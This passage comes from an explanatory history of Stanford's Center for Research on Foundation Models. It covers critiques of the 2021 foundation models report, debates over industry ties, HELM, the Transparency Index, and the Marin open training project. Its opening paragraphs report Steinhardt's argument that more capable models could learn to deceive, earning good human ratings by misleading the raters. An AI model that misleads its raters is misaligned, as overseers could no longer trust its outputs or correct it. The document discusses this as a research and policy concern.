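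Steinhardt argued that if this continued, dangerous abilities could also appear suddenly. A model might become good at hacking before anyone had time to prepare for the misuse. He also expected models to become deceptive as they got better at planning and more aware of their situation. Developers were increasingly training models on human ratings, and a model can earn a good rating by misleading the rater.

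Homogenization would then slow the response. Once many applications depend on the same models and huge datasets, developers can't easily replace them. Steinhardt pointed out that even well-known problems such as harmful stereotypes were still unfixed. By his estimate, new abilities took between six months and five years to go from first signs to widespread use, while institutions often took years or decades to react to a new technology. Governments had needed more than a year for a full policy response to the coronavirus. He therefore wanted researchers to start thinking a decade ahead by forecasting progress, looking for dangerous behavior in existing models and developing ways to detect and prevent it.

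His criticism is fair to the report's introduction but less fair to the whole report, because Tamkin and his co-authors had already discussed emergent deception in the AI safety section. Steinhardt mainly added the argument about timing, which gives a reason to act before the harm is visible. Bommasani and Liang thanked him for his commentary but did not respond to this argument in October.

### Stanford and the technology companies

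Other critics objected more to who had written the report than to what it said. Potts recalled that people on Twitter kept saying the whole Stanford computer science department had produced it. This was wrong, because many computer scientists there had not taken part and many of the writers came from other departments. While working on the report, he had thought of the group as a counterweight to the big technology companies. He was surprised that the public saw the report as "power cheering on power" and grouped Stanford with those companies.

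One reason for this view was that three of the four keynote speakers at the workshop worked for companies. Another was that GPT-3 had reportedly cost $12 million to train, so a university that wanted to train such models would probably need outside help. Whittaker argued that widening access to the necessary computing could still increase the power of the few companies that controlled it. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, the volunteer group whose code had helped the Mistral team, compared industry's control of AI research to the way energy companies had suppressed information about climate change.

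Bommasani accepted part of the criticism. He told Potts that Stanford might well be closer to Google than to a poorly funded university, and that people moved between Stanford and Google. He said the report was not the product of any particular funding and that its writers should perhaps have stated this. But he denied that Stanford's students and faculty were any different from those elsewhere, and said of the accusation, "I don't think it's appropriate."

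He was also frustrated that so few critics referred to the report's text, especially since its sections on society were severe about the models. He was probably right about much of what he saw on Twitter, but Marcus and Davis quoted the report repeatedly, and Steinhardt also referred to its text.

Bommasani's denial seems aimed at a charge of bad faith. The more serious criticism is that even honest researchers may be slower to criticize companies that fund their work or hire their students. Potts saw this more clearly. He did not feel that Google influenced him, but he admitted that the money and the jobs were real ties, and thought the best he could do was act as though they didn't bind him. He raised the subject again with Liang on the same podcast two months later, and was less sure of himself. He worried most that his students' job prospects might affect what he was willing to say. Liang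 said the problem was on his mind too.

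## What the center set out to do, and what it has done by 2026

Stanford HAI launched the center in August 2021 and said the center's members would study foundation models across disciplines, from the technology to its effects on society. They would also develop open, easy-to-use tools and rigorous principles for training and evaluating the models, so that a wider range of people could "meaningfully critique and improve them." John Etchemendy added that the center would work with other AI researchers to establish professional norms.

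### The case for a university

In section 1.3 of the report, Bommasani and colleagues argue that universities should have a large part in this work. They thought auditing the social consequences after companies had made the main technical decisions would be too late. They wanted ethicists, lawyers and social scientists involved from the start, and universities already had all of them in one place.

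Bommasani and colleagues next argued that companies have good commercial reasons to make models accurate, reliable and efficient, but little reason to do work whose benefits they can't charge for. They compared this to drug companies neglecting malaria because the people who need treatment are poor. Companies may also ignore harms to others, such as lost jobs or damage to the information a democracy depends on. Universities, by contrast, exist to produce and share knowledge.

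Universities were also losing access to the technology. Deep learning had at first made AI research more open, because researchers got used to publishing their code and data, and free software made it easy to build on others' work. Foundation models were reversing this. Academics could still look for bias in a released model such as BERT, but finding a flaw doesn't show how to build a model without it. Bommasani and colleagues thought that better models might have to look quite different from existing ones, and that testing this would take large-scale experiments.

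The 2021 report suggested that governments pay for the computing, as they had paid for the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider, and described a proposed US National Research Cloud as a first step. It also considered pooling volunteers' computers, as Folding@home does to simulate proteins, but slow connections between the machines made it hard to train models this way.

The arguments about incentives and access are stronger than the one about disciplines. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that companies ultimately decide how to deploy the models. A university's ethicists could therefore get involved as late as any outside auditor, unless the university built models itself or the companies listened to it.

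### Liang's plans in 2022

Ten months after the launch, Liang described three pillars of the center's work on the CS224U Podcast. Under "social responsibility," the center's members would document and evaluate models, push for transparency and build community norms. Under "technical advances," they would provide the infrastructure for research on new designs and training methods. Under "applications," they would work with other departments on those departments' data and problems.

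He told Potts, "I don't think we'll ever compete with OpenAI or Google on this front." The center planned to train models of about 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth the size of GPT-3, because he thought a moderate scale was almost necessary for studying emergent behavior.

Liang also said that if the center found a serious problem in a company's model, it would tell the company first and criticize it publicly only if it didn't fix the problem when given the chance. He compared this to finding a security hole in software, where announcing the flaw immediately would help attackers.

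Potts then posed a harder case, in which a company had invested heavily in a model, let the center audit it in good faith, and could not or would not fix the problems the center found. Liang said it would be interesting when that came up, and pointed out that companies know much more than outsiders about the harm their models do. His approach makes sense for a flaw that the company can repair, but it is less clear what it would mean in Potts's case, since Liang set no deadline and the center had no staff for audits.

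### HELM

A foundation model has no single use, so it is hard to test like a finished product. In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues proposed testing such models on a representative set of possible uses and publishing the results, much as manufacturers publish data sheets for metals and plastics. The center's main attempt at this is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). Liang described its design to Potts in June 2022, while work was still under way.

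The benchmark works like a grid, with a row for each scenario, such as answering questions or summarizing documents, and a column for each thing to measure. Liang gave accuracy, bias, robustness, toxicity and efficiency as examples of the columns. Older benchmarks were usually collections of tasks with one measure each, so researchers might test a model's accuracy on one set of questions and its use of gender pronouns on another. Under the new design, they would check the same answers for both accuracy and bias.

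The grid also shows what information is missing, so that someone who needs it can collect it. Liang said, for example, that the center had no set of questions asked by elderly people or by people who weren't native English speakers.

An ordinary leaderboard ranks models by a single score, and developers compete to climb it. Liang wanted to get away from this because the best model depends on the job. A company that only uses a model to rank documents may not care whether it would write something toxic, but a company building a chatbot does need to care. "There's no CRFM certificate that you get when you do well on this benchmark," he said. He also wanted a website where people could read the models' individual answers, since a rise in accuracy from 35 to 40 percent doesn't show how a model handled the other 60 percent.

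Liang acknowledged that a few thousand test examples can cover only a tiny part of what a model might do, and he didn't think there was a right way to measure bias in a model before anyone had put it to use. Potts worried that developers would start training models specifically to do well on the benchmark, and Liang agreed that it would have to keep changing. So although HELM can help people compare models, a good result doesn't show that a product built on one of them is safe.

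The center's researchers have since extended the approach. AI2050's *Percy Liang*, a profile from the fellowship program that has supported Liang's work since 2022, lists a version of HELM for models that generate images and a method for comparing the efficiency of models that outsiders can use only through a company's servers. It also lists a 2023 study by Creel, Bommasani, Liang and three others, which found what they called "homogeneous outcomes" in machine learning systems already in use. Creel and her co-authors had warned about this pattern in the report's section on the ethics of scale. But the study covered machine learning in general, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of sharing a foundation model.

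### The Transparency Index

The center has also graded AI companies on what they disclose. Its researchers, with others at MIT and Princeton, score each company on 100 indicators, worth one point each. One indicator is whether the company reveals the wages it pays people to prepare data.

The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, covered ten companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives their average score as only 37. Meta came first for its Llama 2 model, and Amazon came last with 12 points. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani said he hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve.

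For a while the index seemed to increase disclosure. Six months after the first edition, the average score across 14 companies had risen to 58 on the same indicators. But the researchers had searched for public information themselves for the first edition, and for the second they asked companies to submit reports. Some of the improvement probably came from companies answering questions nobody had asked them directly before, though that is still a gain in disclosure.

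In the third edition, published in December 2025, the average score for 13 companies fell to 40, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), or 41, according to the center's website. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral AI from 55 to 18.

The researchers had made several indicators stricter and added new ones, so the averages are not directly comparable. The companies' responses are better evidence of a decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design.

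Companies that let others download their models' parameters, or weights, scored higher on average than those that didn't. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both offer downloadable weights, scored only 32 and 26. Anyone can run such a model without knowing what data it was trained on, so downloadable weights solve only part of the access problem the report described.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, rather than to industry-wide pressure. The index has made secrecy much easier to measure, but ranking companies publicly has not been enough to reduce it for long.

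### Training in the open

The center had planned a 20-billion-parameter model, and about three years later a project called Marin surpassed that plan. Liang and the engineer David Hall started Marin at Stanford in 2024, but it soon moved outside the university. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, described it as the center's "open lab," which publishes its data, code, experiments and training logs along with the finished model.

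| Model | Total parameters | Parameters active at a time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | 8 billion | All | Equaled or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | All | Finished in 2025 after repeated instability |
| Marin MoE V1 | 129 billion | 16 billion | Trained on 1 trillion tokens |
| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | Trained on 10 trillion tokens; released October 2026 |
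| Marin 535B | 535 billion | 23 billion | Finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026 |

A token is a word or part of a word. In the last three models, which are mixtures of experts, much of the network consists of separate blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. In the largest model, a routing step picks 8 of 384 blocks for each token, and two more process every token. As a result, the model uses much less computation than its total size suggests.

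The 32-billion-parameter model was trained on borrowed Google chips that could be taken away at any moment, and one full-time person looked after the run. During the run, the model's error suddenly began to jump. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, says the fixes included "QK norm," which rescales the queries and keys before the model multiplies them. The Mistral runs had crashed at this same multiplication four years earlier.

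After that, Hall felt that one person with borrowed machines could take Marin no further. Open Athena, a nonprofit founded in 2024 to bring advanced AI to academia, offered to take the project in, and the full-time staff grew from one to ten. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the nonprofit now employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. The center started the project and its director co-founded it, but the largest models are mainly Open Athena's work.

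The team has also made progress on the "rigorous principles" for training that the center promised in 2021. Before a large run, it publishes a forecast of the model's final loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text), then streams the results live. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the 129-billion-parameter model and Snowball both finished within 1 percent of their targets. He also provides the kind of detail the Mistral team had needed from other groups, describing the faults his team found while preparing the largest run. One was a calculation error that appeared in about one run in ten, about once in 10,000 steps.

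Measured by training computation, Marin has gone well beyond the original idea of a Stanford GPT-3. A common estimate of the number of operations is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For Marin 535B, this gives 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, needed about 3.2 × 10²³, so the Marin run was roughly eight times as large.

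The companies have moved much further in the meantime. Feuer's *Post-Training in the Open* (2026) puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best downloadable models of similar size. He says the later stages of training are hard for an open project because the free software for reinforcement learning is immature and there is little good public data for it. The gap between private and open models has stayed large, as Bommasani and colleagues predicted.

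The computing came from private donors rather than a public research cloud. Google donated it for the early models, and the foundation of Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, paid for the 535-billion-parameter run on 768 Nvidia processors. These gifts made the work possible, but they leave open training dependent on donors with a stake in the industry.

### Norms for releasing models

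In 2022 Liang, Bommasani, Creel and Reich published a proposal called *The time is now to develop community norms for the release of foundation models*. At the time, Google rarely gave outsiders access to its models, OpenAI gave some, and Meta had just released a large model openly. Liang told Potts that the problem was less any individual decision than each organization deciding alone about something that affected everyone. According to Stanford HAI, part of the proposal was to have institutions or the wider community review releases.

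That spring OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published a short joint statement on best practices for deploying language models, and Liang questioned their representatives at an online event. He thought the statement was well-intentioned but only a first step, and wanted companies to commit to specific targets, including safety standards that models would have to meet before deployment.

Developers do not appear to have adopted the shared review that Liang and his co-authors wanted. Five of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index released their models' weights, and no common body decided whether companies should release them. The proposal identified a real problem, but it depended on competing companies voluntarily giving up control.

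Some of the center's members have since advised governments. In September 2024, Bommasani and others commented on draft guidelines from the US government's AI Safety Institute for preventing the misuse of powerful models. In Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), they recommended that developers publish enough about their safety tests for others to repeat them. Only three of 14 major developers had done this for tests of intentional harm. The comment also called for legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith, and better monitoring of how people use models after release.

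On release, they asked the institute to make clear that its guidelines should not discourage open models unless there was evidence of added risk. The 2022 proposal would have had developers justify a release to others, whereas the comment puts more of the burden on those who want to restrict one.

### The term in law and policy

The guidelines were for "dual-use foundation models," so the US government was using the center's term within about three years. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had used the same phrase for powerful models that could pose serious security risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

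The European Union's AI Act uses a different term, "general-purpose AI models." This is very close to "general-purpose model," a name the Stanford group rejected in 2021 because it didn't convey that the model was unfinished. The Act addresses that point in its rules. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, Article 53 requires a model's provider to give technical documentation to the companies that build on it.

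### Startups and the largest companies

One of the report's forecasts can now be checked. Bommasani and colleagues expected foundation models to keep getting more expensive to develop, so that even startups such as OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21 Labs would find it difficult to compete with the largest technology companies, which had more computing power, users and data.

Secure Privacy counts two of the three, OpenAI and Anthropic, among the most capable model developers, along with Google, so the forecast was wrong about at least some startups.

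The reasoning behind it has proved more accurate. Costs rose enormously, and very few organizations can afford to develop the most advanced models, as the report predicted. OpenAI and Anthropic kept up partly by taking money and computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The report treated startups and big technology companies as rivals and missed the possibility that the big companies would fund the startups' models.

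### The center in 2026

The center is still part of HAI and still draws on more than ten departments. In November 2026 Stanford HAI listed Liang as the center's director. The center's website describes work in technical foundations, beneficial applications, societal impact and AI policy. The first three roughly match the pillars Liang named in 2022. When Potts suggested that year that the center might one day need lobbyists in Washington, Liang replied that this wasn't exactly his cup of tea, but policy is now a separate area of the center's work.

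Liang had also hoped that the work would spread beyond Stanford and that no single university would govern it. Marin's move to Open Athena is a step toward that, though it means the center no longer employs the engineers behind the largest open training effort it started.

Stanford CRFM lists Google, the McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Futures and HAI among the center's supporters, without giving amounts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several other developers have given the center free use of their models, and Google, Microsoft and Together have provided computing. Liang co-founded Together, according to the speaker biography for Liang's 2026 talk *Marin*.

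These ties partly support the 2021 charge that Stanford was too close to the industry. The center depends on developers for access to the models it evaluates, and its director has his own company in the field. But its researchers have published results that embarrass their supporters. The 2025 Transparency Index gave Google, one of the center's funders, no points for basic information about its models.
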